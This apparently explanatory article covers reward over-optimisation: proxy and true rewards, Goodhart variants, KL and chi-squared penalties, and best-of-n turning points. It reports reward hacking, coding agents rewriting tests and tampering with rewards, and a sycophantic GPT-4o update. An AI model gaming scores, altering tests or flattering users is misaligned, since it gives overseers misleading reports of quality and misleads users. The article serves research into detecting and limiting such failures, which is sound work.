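# How methods for limiting reward over-optimisation compare as optimisation pressure rises

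## Proxy rewards, optimisation strength and the methods that limit the damage

Reward over-optimisation is a failure of AI systems that learn from a score or use one to select their outputs. Developers usually cannot measure the quality they want while a system trains, so they optimise a measurable substitute, such as the rating from a model that imitates human raters or the number of software tests passed. At first, quality improves as the score rises. With further optimisation, the score can keep rising while quality falls.

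Engineers have many methods for limiting this damage, and two that look equally good under weak optimisation can differ greatly under strong optimisation. This is largely because the easy improvements come first, so a test with weak optimisation measures how quickly each method makes them. It shows little about how quickly the damage builds up afterwards, which can decide how the methods rank under strong optimisation.

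The score may not show that a model is being over-optimised. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made the model validate nearly anything a user told it. The company withdrew the update three days later. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, part of an online course on training language models, notes that the training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's metrics.

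### True reward, proxy reward and reward models

The *true reward*, $R(x,y)$, is the quality people want from output $y$ given input $x$. The *proxy reward*, $\hat R(x,y)$, is the measurable score that developers optimise in its place. The model being optimised is the *policy*, $\pi(y\mid x)$, a probability distribution over outputs for each input. Its average true and proxy rewards are $J(\pi)$ and $\hat J(\pi)$.

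Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a test for over-optimisation: from one stage of optimisation to the next, the proxy reward $\hat J$ rises while the true reward $J$ falls. *Reward hacking* is a broader term for scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the proxy instead of doing the intended task, and it need not lower the true reward. Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic prompt revision raised an AI judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

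Both failures differ from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that an over-optimised model does get better at the proxy, and the problem is the metric.

For chat assistants the classic proxy is a *reward model*, which learns from comparisons. People look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training adjusts the reward model until its scores predict their choices. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. With $r$ for the reward, the probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

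$$P(y_1 \succ y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A one-point lead therefore means that people are predicted to choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a three-point lead means 95%. Only differences between scores matter, so a score of zero has no meaning of its own. People compared only the kinds of answer that the model was writing at the time. Fitting scores to those comparisons doesn't guarantee sensible scores for new kinds of answer, which strong optimisation tends to produce.

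Other proxies have a similar weakness. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI judges, which replace human raters but pass their own biases on to the policy, and programs that run unit tests or check the final answer. A program that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess as much credit as a sound derivation.

Researchers cannot measure the true reward directly, so they often substitute a *gold reward*, a fixed scorer against which they can check the proxy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model as the gold reward, in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of answers labelled by the large model, then optimised against a small model while grading with the large one. The gold reward first rose and later fell. The researchers acknowledge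 that this design leaves out any gap between what raters mark as better and what people actually want.

### Two ways to push, and a measure of drift

*Best-of-n sampling* draws $n$ outputs from the *reference policy*, which is the starting model, and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. It doesn't change the model's weights, so every output it returns is one the starting model could have written. Raising $n$ makes the pool more likely to contain a rare output, which may be a good answer or a bad one that the proxy overrates.

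Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so that high-scoring outputs become more probable round after round. Small changes accumulate, and outputs that the starting model would almost never have produced can become routine. To hold this in check, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy. The standard measure of drift is the *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler):

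$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

KL divergence is in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. If the reference policy gives two possible answers equal probability and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is $0.9\ln 1.8+0.1\ln 0.2$, or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two policies in the formula gives 0.51, so KL is not strictly a distance, though practitioners often call it one.

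Reinforcement learning with a *KL penalty* then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the objective includes the second term because a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. $\beta$ sets how strongly drift from the reference policy is penalised. Lambert derives the ideal solution, in which each answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times $e^{\hat R/\beta}$. At $\beta=1$, a one-point lead in proxy reward multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by 2.7. At $\beta=0.1$, the same lead multiplies them by about 22,000, so a small scoring error that was harmless at $\beta=1$ can determine which answer the policy favours.

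*Optimisation strength* means how strongly developers optimise the proxy. They can measure it in samples, training steps, nats of drift or points of proxy reward gained, and the choice of unit can change the outcome of a comparison. For best-of-n sampling, the drift is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$ nats. This limit is about 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples and 10.0 for 60,000, so taking sixty times as many samples raises it by only about four nats.

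KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from the reference policy, but does not measure whether it moved towards the proxy's mistakes. Wahi illustrates this with three worthless outputs that the reference policy produces equally often. The proxy wrongly scores the second output 1 and the others 0. A policy that puts 70% of its probability on the first output has drifted 0.28 nats but produces the overrated output only 15% of the time. Another policy has drifted only 0.013 nats but produces the overrated output 40% of the time.

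### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The general principle is older than machine learning. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, argued that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when policymakers use it to control the economy. The popular version of *Goodhart's law*, which came later, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

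*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms covered by that slogan. In the paper's basic picture, a regulator cares about a goal $G$ but can see only a metric $M$, and keeps the options for which $M$ exceeds some threshold. A higher threshold means stronger optimisation.

*Regressional* Goodhart can arise from random error alone. If the metric equals the goal plus random error, the options that score highest are partly good and partly lucky, so on average they are worse than their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team on height alone, where taller players tend to be better but the tallest candidates will not be the best.

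In *extremal* Goodhart, selection reaches extreme cases where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal breaks down. For example, an anemometer may read too low in winds beyond its design limits, so measured wind speed may predict storm damage on ordinary days but not in the worst storms.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when acting on the world changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. For example, if a developer uses a map of wind speeds to choose a site and builds many windmills there, the windmills slow the wind, so the map is no longer accurate for that site.

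The *adversarial* variant involves another agent with its own goals. In a possibly apocryphal story, British authorities in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

The right safeguard depends on why the proxy fails. If the only problem is well-behaved noise, the option with the highest score is still the best bet. Gao and colleagues show that if true reward and noise are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, a fixed fraction of a point of true reward. That fraction is the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the two variances, so if the variances are equal, half of each gain is real. True reward never falls as proxy reward rises, so a method that limits optimisation only sacrifices quality. Under extremal Goodhart, limiting optimisation helps because it keeps the system within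 the range where the proxy works. The same cautious method can therefore do worse than a less cautious one under weak optimisation and better under strong optimisation.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline they observed to the extremal variant. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They did not expect adversarial effects in their own experiments because they judged the models of 2022 too weak to produce them, and they warned that their results might not hold for stronger models. In 2026, Wang and colleagues listed rewriting tests and tampering with the reward among the exploits used by AI agents that write code.

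Extremal failures are also hard to predict. The change can be sharp, as *Embedded Agency* points out, and ordinary outputs show no sign of it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) concludes that an algorithm can pass tests that don't detect nonlinear effects and then go wrong in deployment.

### Five families of control method

A *control method* here is any technique meant to limit the harm from optimising an imperfect proxy. Published methods fall roughly into five families.

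One family of methods limits how far the policy drifts from a reference policy. It includes the KL penalty, which according to Lambert most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still use in 2026. Some researchers replace KL with another measure of divergence. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a study of robot planning, reports that the chi-squared divergence provides guarantees that KL cannot.

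Developers can also stop training or sampling early, before the true reward starts to fall. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes early stopping and staying close to a base policy as the two usual ways to limit optimisation.

Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons as the policy changes, or train several reward models and combine their scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) compares the common rules for combining scores, which include taking the mean, taking the lowest score and marking down answers on which the models disagree. If three reward models score an answer 4, 4 and 1, the mean is 3 and the lowest score is 1.

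The worst-case rule is a form of *pessimism*, which means scoring an output low where the proxy is uncertain. Cautious selection rules apply pessimism when choosing among outputs. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adds it to best-of-n sampling, so that an unfamiliar answer with a high proxy score is not automatically chosen.

The last family of methods penalises detected reward hacking or discards the affected answers. *IR$^3$* (2026) first tries to identify the part of the reward that comes from hacking, then either subtracts that part during training or filters out the answers that depend on it.

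Each of these methods has drawbacks. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a small experiment in which raising the KL penalty cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. Training in that setting would have suppressed the hack without the penalty, which kept the policy close to the starting model's worse mixture of answers. Limiting drift helps when the starting model is better than the one training would otherwise produce.

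### A ranking that reverses

Suppose two control methods, A and B, let a policy move a distance $d$ from the reference policy, and suppose their true rewards are

$$A(d)=d(1-0.1d),\qquad B(d)=d(0.9-0.05d).$$

Both curves are invented, but they have the same shape as one that Gao and colleagues fitted to experimental data, which is a gain proportional to the distance minus a loss proportional to the distance squared.

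| Distance $d$ | True reward, method A | True reward, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 3.25 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 4.05 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 4.00 |

A test that stops at $d=1$ shows method A slightly ahead of B, by a margin that a little measurement noise could hide. The methods tie at $d=2$. This is the *crossover*, the optimisation strength at which two control methods change rank on true reward. By $d=10$, A has lost everything it gained, while B is still at 4.0. A researcher who chose A based on the short test and then optimised hard would therefore have chosen the worse method.

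The short test misleads because the losses are still small at $d=1$. The loss terms take only 0.10 from A and 0.05 from B, while the gain terms add 1.0 and 0.9, so A's doubled rate of damage hardly affects the result. At $d=10$ the losses are 10 and 5. Even with early stopping, A can reach at most 2.5, at $d=5$, while B can reach 4.05. A is still the better choice for someone who will never go past $d=1$, so which method is better depends on how hard the optimisation will be.

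Damage grows faster under some methods than others, partly because of where the proxy's errors lie. Wahi sets up a case with two proxies and only five possible outputs, which is small enough to compute exactly. One proxy overrates outputs that are rare under the reference policy, and the other overrates the most common output.

| Output | Reference probability | True reward | Rare-error proxy | Common-error proxy |
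|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The reference policy earns an average true reward of 0.31. Under the rare-error proxy, best-of-n sampling raises this to 0.68 with 8 draws, which often include the excellent output c and seldom include e. The average falls to 0.35 with 64 draws and 0.10 with 1,000, when e is almost always drawn and selected. Wahi compares this with a method of limited reach, a simplified stand-in for rewording a prompt within a fixed budget, which can shift the probabilities only a limited distance along one line. At its full budget, this method earns 0.60, which is less than best-of-n sampling earns with 8 draws but more than it earns with 64.

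Under the common-error proxy, best-of-n sampling brings no early improvement. Two draws are enough to lower the true reward from 0.31 to 0.18. The method of limited reach also does badly, ending at a true reward of 0.04, because the proxy overrates the output that the reference policy already gives half the time.

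## Theory of when more optimisation lowers the true reward

Wahi's two proxies differ only in which outputs they overrate, but under best-of-n sampling, the true reward rises and then falls with one, and falls from the second draw onwards with the other. Theorists have worked out more generally which kinds of error produce which curve. The shape depends heavily on how common very large errors are and whether they tend to occur on good or bad outputs.

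### Independent noise

In the simplest model of error, introduced in the discussion of Goodhart's law, the proxy reward is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, where $X$ and $Z$ are both normally distributed, here with mean zero. The expected true reward for a given proxy reward then rises linearly with the proxy reward, with slope $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$. The numerator is the covariance of the true and proxy rewards, which equals $\mathrm{Var}(X)$ because the noise is independent of the true reward, and the denominator is the variance of the proxy reward.

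Take $\mathrm{Var}(X)=1$ and $\mathrm{Var}(Z)=3$, which makes three-quarters of the variation in scores noise. The slope is 1/4, and best-of-n sampling gives these averages:

| Draws | Proxy reward of the winner | True reward of the winner | True reward with a perfect proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 1.25 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 6.48 | 1.62 | 3.24 |
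| 10,000 | 7.70 | 1.93 | 3.85 |

With 10,000 draws, the proxy overstates the winner's quality by almost six points, but more draws still raise that quality. Because of the noise, the gain is half what a perfect proxy would bring.

Gao and colleagues show that the formula also holds approximately when the noise isn't normally distributed but stays within narrow limits. The gold rewards they measured fell under strong optimisation, so noise of this kind cannot be the whole explanation.

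*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the strong assumption of independence but keeps both variables normal. If the true reward has variance $a$, the error has variance $b$ and their covariance is $c$, the slope becomes $(a+c)/(a+b+2c)$. The paper studies the case $a>b$, where the slope stays positive. In the example above, the error has the larger variance, and a covariance of −1.2 would make the slope −0.125, so even mild selection would lower the true reward. Because the relationship is still linear, jointly normal variables can produce a steady gain or a steady loss, but not a gain followed by a loss.

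Majka and El-Mhamdi also find that as the threshold on proxy reward rises, the correlation between proxy and true reward among outputs above it shrinks towards zero, even while their average true reward keeps growing. They call this *benign* Goodhart. In the independent example, the correlation is 0.5 across all outputs but about 0.15 among those whose proxy reward is more than three standard deviations above average. A developer who saw this drop could wrongly conclude that optimisation had begun to lower the true reward.

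### Heavy-tailed error

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. They are much more common under a *heavy-tailed* distribution, where the probability that an error exceeds $x$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$.

The table compares a good output, with true reward 1, and a poor one, with true reward 0. It shows how many times more likely the good output is than the poor one to score above a threshold, for three kinds of independent error. The normal error has standard deviation 1, the exponential error has mean 1, and the power-law error exceeds $z$ with probability $z^{-3}$ for any $z$ above 1.

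| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 43 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 291 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 14,800 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

If the error is normally distributed, raising the threshold increases the good output's advantage over the poor one. With exponential error, the advantage stays constant. With power-law error, it gradually disappears, because an output that clears a very high threshold almost certainly does so because of a huge error, and a poor output is nearly as likely to receive one as a good output.

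*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* works out how the average true reward changes as selection on the proxy gets stricter, assuming true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the proxy's error is exponentially distributed, the average rises and then levels off. With a mean error of 0.25, it rises from 0.5 to 0.77. If the error follows a power law, the average rises and then falls sharply back to 0.5, the same as choosing at random. The paper calls the first pattern *weak* Goodhart and the second *strong* Goodhart. Its rule of thumb for the power-law case is that with a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and true reward, selecting more strictly than the top 49% may already be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

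A KL penalty does not always prevent reward over-optimisation, even though it penalises the policy for making rare outputs common. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have both an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

The construction is simple. Let the policy behave as before 99% of the time, and give the remaining 1% to outputs whose errors exceed 1,000. This adds at least 10 points to the average proxy reward. With the power-law error from the table, it costs only about 0.15 nats. Giving 0.01% to outputs with errors above 100,000 adds at least as much and costs about 0.002 nats. With exponential error, both changes would cost about 10 nats. The average true reward hardly moves, because nearly all the outputs are the ones the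 starting policy would have written. (A chi-squared penalty would rise instead of falling as the chosen outputs became rarer.)

The opposite result holds when the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward. If the true reward has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises it without limit. Kwa and colleagues find the same contrast between heavy-tailed and light-tailed error when they drop the KL penalty and instead select outputs above a rising threshold, but the light-tailed result then requires the error's tail to shrink faster than any exponential. The exponential column of the table shows why this stricter condition is needed.

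These theorems prove that bad policies with a high penalised score exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary training with a fixed penalty lets both the proxy reward and the KL divergence grow, which may still improve the true reward. They worry more about developers holding the divergence at a fixed target. Once a policy trained this way has learned to hack occasionally, it can keep raising its score by making the hacks more extreme, and it can free some of the allowed divergence for this by letting ordinary answers get worse.

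### Whether real errors have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

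Sampling seldom reaches the extremes, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would drift more than 13 nats, for a gain of less than 0.03 points. The theorem, by contrast, describes enormous gains for little drift. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are also light-tailed.

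Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, are more pessimistic. They adopt the weak and strong regimes, and argue that the outcome depends mainly on whether the error or the true reward has the thicker tail. They consider the strong regime a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy for human preferences leaves many aspects of behaviour unconstrained and the error can grow along any of them. They say nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because the true reward can't be written down, so developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

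The argument about unconstrained aspects, though reasonable, does not show that the errors have heavy tails, and the measurements by Kwa and colleagues are weak evidence that they do not. Developers can also prevent a heavy-tailed proxy by capping its score, as a pass-or-fail test does. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can distort the task when the real stakes are unbounded. For example, an agent that trades shares on a capped reward has no incentive to avoid enormous losses.

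More optimisation can also lower the true reward when the error is light-tailed. Gao and colleagues saw gold rewards fall, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the cause was dependence between the error and the true reward. They give an example in which true rewards follow a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from the average, and it adds normal error with a standard deviation of 2 to the rest. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. Even so, the average true reward of outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold falls from 0.74 at a threshold of 1 to 0.57 at 2 and 0.34 at 3. The proxy adds no error to excellent outputs, so the highest scores go to middling outputs with large positive errors.

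The average in this example falls to about 0.31 and then rises slowly towards 1, rather than eventually going to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state. It rises because, at extreme thresholds, the middling outputs that pass come from the top of their range. Either way, the example lacks the unlimited gain that independence would guarantee.

Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a worse case, in which the errors are heavy-tailed and the largest ones fall on the worst outputs. The true reward then falls to its minimum instead of returning to its starting level. They reserve the word "strong" for this outcome, so the fall to 0.5 described earlier counts as weak in their scheme. Surprisingly, a lighter tail makes the decline faster. Doubling a high threshold eventually divides the average true reward by four for one setting of the tail and by eight for a lighter tail. Ranking proxies by tail thickness alone would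 therefore put these two in the wrong order.

### A geometric reason for the turn

The geometry of the possible policies, like noise, can make the true reward rise and then fall as optimisation increases. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) found this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, where they studied agents that take many steps, such as a program moving around a grid.

They describe each policy by its *occupancy measure*, $\eta^\pi$, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy thus becomes a point in a space with one coordinate per pair of state and action. Its expected reward is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the corresponding rewards:

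$$J_R(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\eta^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

This makes a reward function a direction in the space, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction. An agent has to reach a state before it can act there, so only some points are achievable. These points fill a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that always take the same action in the same state.

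The true and proxy rewards are two directions separated by an angle. Karwowski and colleagues measure this angle after discarding any part of the rewards that doesn't affect how achievable policies compare. At 0°, the two rewards rank all policies identically. At any angle below 90°, moving straight along the proxy direction from inside the polytope also raises the true reward.

The true reward can start to fall once the policy reaches the boundary. The policy cannot go through a face, so it turns and moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, even if that direction lowers the true reward.

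Suppose the proxy and true reward directions are 60° apart. While the policy moves freely, each unit of distance adds 1 to the proxy reward and 0.5 to the true reward. After two units, the policy meets a face. The best available direction along the face is 60° from the proxy direction, on the side away from the true reward, so it is 120° from the true reward direction. Each further unit adds 0.5 to the proxy reward and subtracts 0.5 from the true reward. After two units along the face, the proxy reward has risen from 2 to 3 and the true reward has fallen from 1 to 0.

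Under steepest ascent, the policy always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Each time the policy turns, its new direction points further away from the proxy than the last, so it gains less proxy reward per unit of distance. This widening angle also makes a fall in true reward more likely as optimisation gets stronger.

An early-stopping rule follows. Suppose a developer knows that the true reward lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy but does not know on which side. A step at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy could then be as much as $\varphi+\theta$ from the true reward, and it is certain to help only if that sum is below 90°. The proxy gain per unit of distance is $\cos\varphi$ times the length of the proxy's reward vector, so the developer should stop as soon as

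$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}}<\sin\theta\times(\text{length of the proxy's reward vector}).$$

In the example the limit is $\sin 60^\circ=0.87$. The first stretch gains 1 per unit and passes. The stretch along the face gains 0.5, so the rule stops the policy at the face, where the true reward is highest. (The pseudocode printed in the paper has this inequality the wrong way round.)

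Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory in small simulated worlds: grids, grids with a cliff edge, randomly generated environments with up to 512 states, and branching trees. In each world, they drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and blended it with the other in varying proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy at a range of strengths, using two definitions of strength. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases. Because the rewards were drawn at random and the worlds were simple, this figure does not estimate how often a learned reward model fails.

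Early stopping prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss occurs because the rule has to stop optimisation when any true reward within the angle $\theta$ could start to fall, even though most of them would still be rising. If a developer sets $\theta$ too low, early stopping is no longer guaranteed to prevent a fall.

### The turning point in best-of-n sampling

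Best-of-n sampling has only one setting to choose, which makes its curve easier to analyse. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, replace each proxy score with its percentile $u$ among outputs of the reference policy, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The best of $n$ draws then has the probability density $nu^{n-1}$, whatever the original scores looked like. If outputs at percentile $u$ have an average true reward of $r(u)$, the expected true reward is

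$$f(n)=\int_0^1 r(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

For example, if the true reward at proxy percentile $u$ is $r(u)=u-u^{25}$, it rises with the proxy up to about the 87th percentile, then falls sharply to zero at the top. The expected true reward is 0.46 with one draw, 0.67 with five, 0.62 with ten and 0.19 with 100. Khalaf and colleagues call the setting with the highest expected true reward, here $n=5$, the *hacking threshold*.

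They prove that such a curve has at most one turning point if three assumptions hold. First, stronger optimisation must shift probability towards higher percentiles, so that the ratio of the new density to the old one always increases with $u$. Second, the relative rate at which each output's probability changes must increase smoothly with $u$. Third, the true reward must be bounded. Best-of-n sampling meets the first two assumptions.

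The last assumption is too weak for the conclusion. A counterexample is a true reward of 1 for outputs between the 30th and 60th percentiles and between the 99th and 99.9th, and 0 for all others. The expected true reward is 0.31 with one draw, 0.09 with ten and 0.70 with 250, then falls towards zero with more draws, so the curve changes direction twice. The theorem holds if $r(u)$ changes direction at most once.

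With that restriction, the slope of $r(u)$ at each end gives a rough guide to which of four shapes the curve takes:

| Shape of the curve | Among the lowest-scoring outputs, true reward | Among the highest-scoring outputs, true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | rises with the proxy | rises with the proxy |
| Gain, then loss | rises with the proxy | falls as the proxy rises |
| Loss, then gain | falls as the proxy rises | rises with the proxy |
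| Immediate loss | falls as the proxy rises | falls as the proxy rises |

In the third shape, which Khalaf and colleagues name "reward grokking", a short test shows only the early loss, the reverse of the usual problem, so a developer who gives up early misses the later gain. The table is only a guide. The slope of $r(u)$ at the top determines how the curve ends, but the slope at the bottom does not always determine how it begins, even if $r(u)$ turns just once. With $r(u)=1+0.1u-u^2$, for example, quality rises slightly among the lowest-scoring outputs and falls among the highest, yet the expected true reward falls from the start.

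The table also treats $n$ as a number that can go below 1, but real sampling starts at one draw. If the turning point is below $n = 1$, a developer sees only what happens after it.

### Finding the turning point from true rewards

Khalaf and colleagues turn the theory into an algorithm, HedgeTune. The developer collects a calibration sample of outputs, each with a proxy score and a true reward, and converts the proxy scores to percentiles. HedgeTune then looks for the value of $n$ at which the slope of the curve is zero:

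$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0.$$

The factor multiplying $r(u)$ is the rate at which each percentile gains or loses probability as $n$ grows. It is positive above the percentile $e^{-1/n}$, which is the 82nd percentile at $n=5$, and negative below it. Increasing $n$ raises the expected true reward as long as the outputs gaining probability have a higher weighted average true reward than the outputs losing it. The turning point is where the two averages are equal.

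The same method can tune *soft best-of-n sampling*, which draws $n$ outputs and picks one at random, giving outputs with higher proxy scores a greater chance. A parameter $\lambda$ sets how strongly the scores affect the choice. At $\lambda=0$ every output is equally likely to be picked, and at very large $\lambda$ the procedure becomes ordinary best-of-n sampling. A developer can therefore reduce $\lambda$ while keeping $n$ large.

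In their first test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy agree with the true reward except among the highest scores, where they reversed the relationship. When they reversed only the top 5%, at about 50 draws or more the tuned soft method achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n sampling.

The second test was closer to practice. The researchers trained small reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, which served as the gold reward, and in some runs they corrupted a quarter of the labels. They then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where over-optimisation appeared, tuning $n$ or $\lambda$ kept the gold reward at its peak. For proxies that conflicted with the gold reward throughout, the best setting was $\lambda=0$, which means not using the proxy.

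*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) extends the idea from one setting to several. Its method, the sharpened logarithmic opinion pool (SLOP), combines language models and reward models by multiplying their probabilities, each raised to its own power. It chooses the powers using calibration examples. A power can be negative, which lets the method make use of a model that is reliably wrong.

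The first experiment paired a vision-language model with an artificial proxy of adjustable accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, using 200 questions for calibration and 4,041 for testing. The model alone scored 66.1% when it always gave its most probable answer. The calibrated combination generally did better than either the model or the proxy alone. When the proxy's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, a version equivalent to HedgeTune could only ignore the proxy, while SLOP gave it a negative power and gained from it.

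Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino also pooled four small language models on school mathematics problems, again with 200 calibration examples. One model wrote up to 200 candidate answers and all four scored them. With Gemma-3-1B as the writer, picking the candidate with the highest pooled score solved 62.8% of the problems on average, against 59.4% for the best version of best-of-n sampling and 43.7% for Gemma alone. With Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four, SLOP solved 84.3% and best-of-n sampling 84.5%. These tests show that calibration can combine imperfect scorers well. They are weaker evidence about strong optimisation, because 200 candidates is a modest number and best-of-n sampling had not collapsed at that number.

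All of this requires access to some true rewards, which are easy to obtain for mathematics problems with known answers. For open-ended chat, Khalaf and colleagues suggest using an AI judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use, but each of these is another proxy, and its mistakes carry over to the tuned setting. The early-stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues may also require expert judgements of the true reward to bound the angle reliably. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines a further limit, which is how much drift a proxy's own preference data can support.

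Stronger optimisation also requires more true rewards. The result of best-of-100 sampling depends mostly on outputs in the top few percent of proxy scores, and a random calibration sample of 200 outputs has about two in the top 1%. If the proxy fails only among the top 0.1%, a sample of that size will usually contain none of the outputs on which it fails.

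## Theory and tests of penalties and selection rules under strong optimisation

A developer can reduce the harm from a scorer's errors, even those too rare for calibration to reveal, by limiting how much more likely optimisation makes any one output. Some penalties and selection rules do this far better than others, though the difference is often hard to see when optimisation is weak.

### Exponential and linear reweighting

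Like KL divergence, the chi-squared divergence measures drift from the reference policy, but it uses the squared relative change in each output's probability:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-1\right)^2.$$

Suppose a developer maximises the average proxy reward minus $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\chi^2$. Each extra bit of probability for output $y$ earns proxy reward at the rate $\hat R(y)$ and costs $\beta(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)-1)$ in penalty. At the optimum, the net gain is the same for every output the policy still produces, since otherwise moving probability from one output to another would help. Solving for $\pi$ gives

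$$\pi_{\chi^2}(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\frac{\hat R(y)-\tau}{\beta}\right),$$

where the cut-off $\tau$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Outputs that score below $\tau$ disappear.

Under a KL penalty the cost is $\beta(\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))+1)$, and the same argument leads to the exponential rule that Lambert derives:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{KL}}(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat R(y)/\beta}.$$

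The chi-squared and KL policies are nearly the same when $\beta$ is large compared with the differences between scores. No output then falls below the cut-off, so the chi-squared policy multiplies each output's reference probability by exactly $1+(\hat R(y)-\bar R)/\beta$, where $\bar R$ is the average proxy reward under the reference policy. The KL policy multiplies it by roughly $e^{(\hat R(y)-\bar R)/\beta}$, which is the same to first order.

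They differ when $\beta$ is small. For example, suppose the reference policy produces a particular output once in 10,000 draws, and the proxy mistakenly scores that output 10 and everything else 0.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Its probability, KL penalty | Its probability, chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.011% | 0.011% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 69% | 0.11% |
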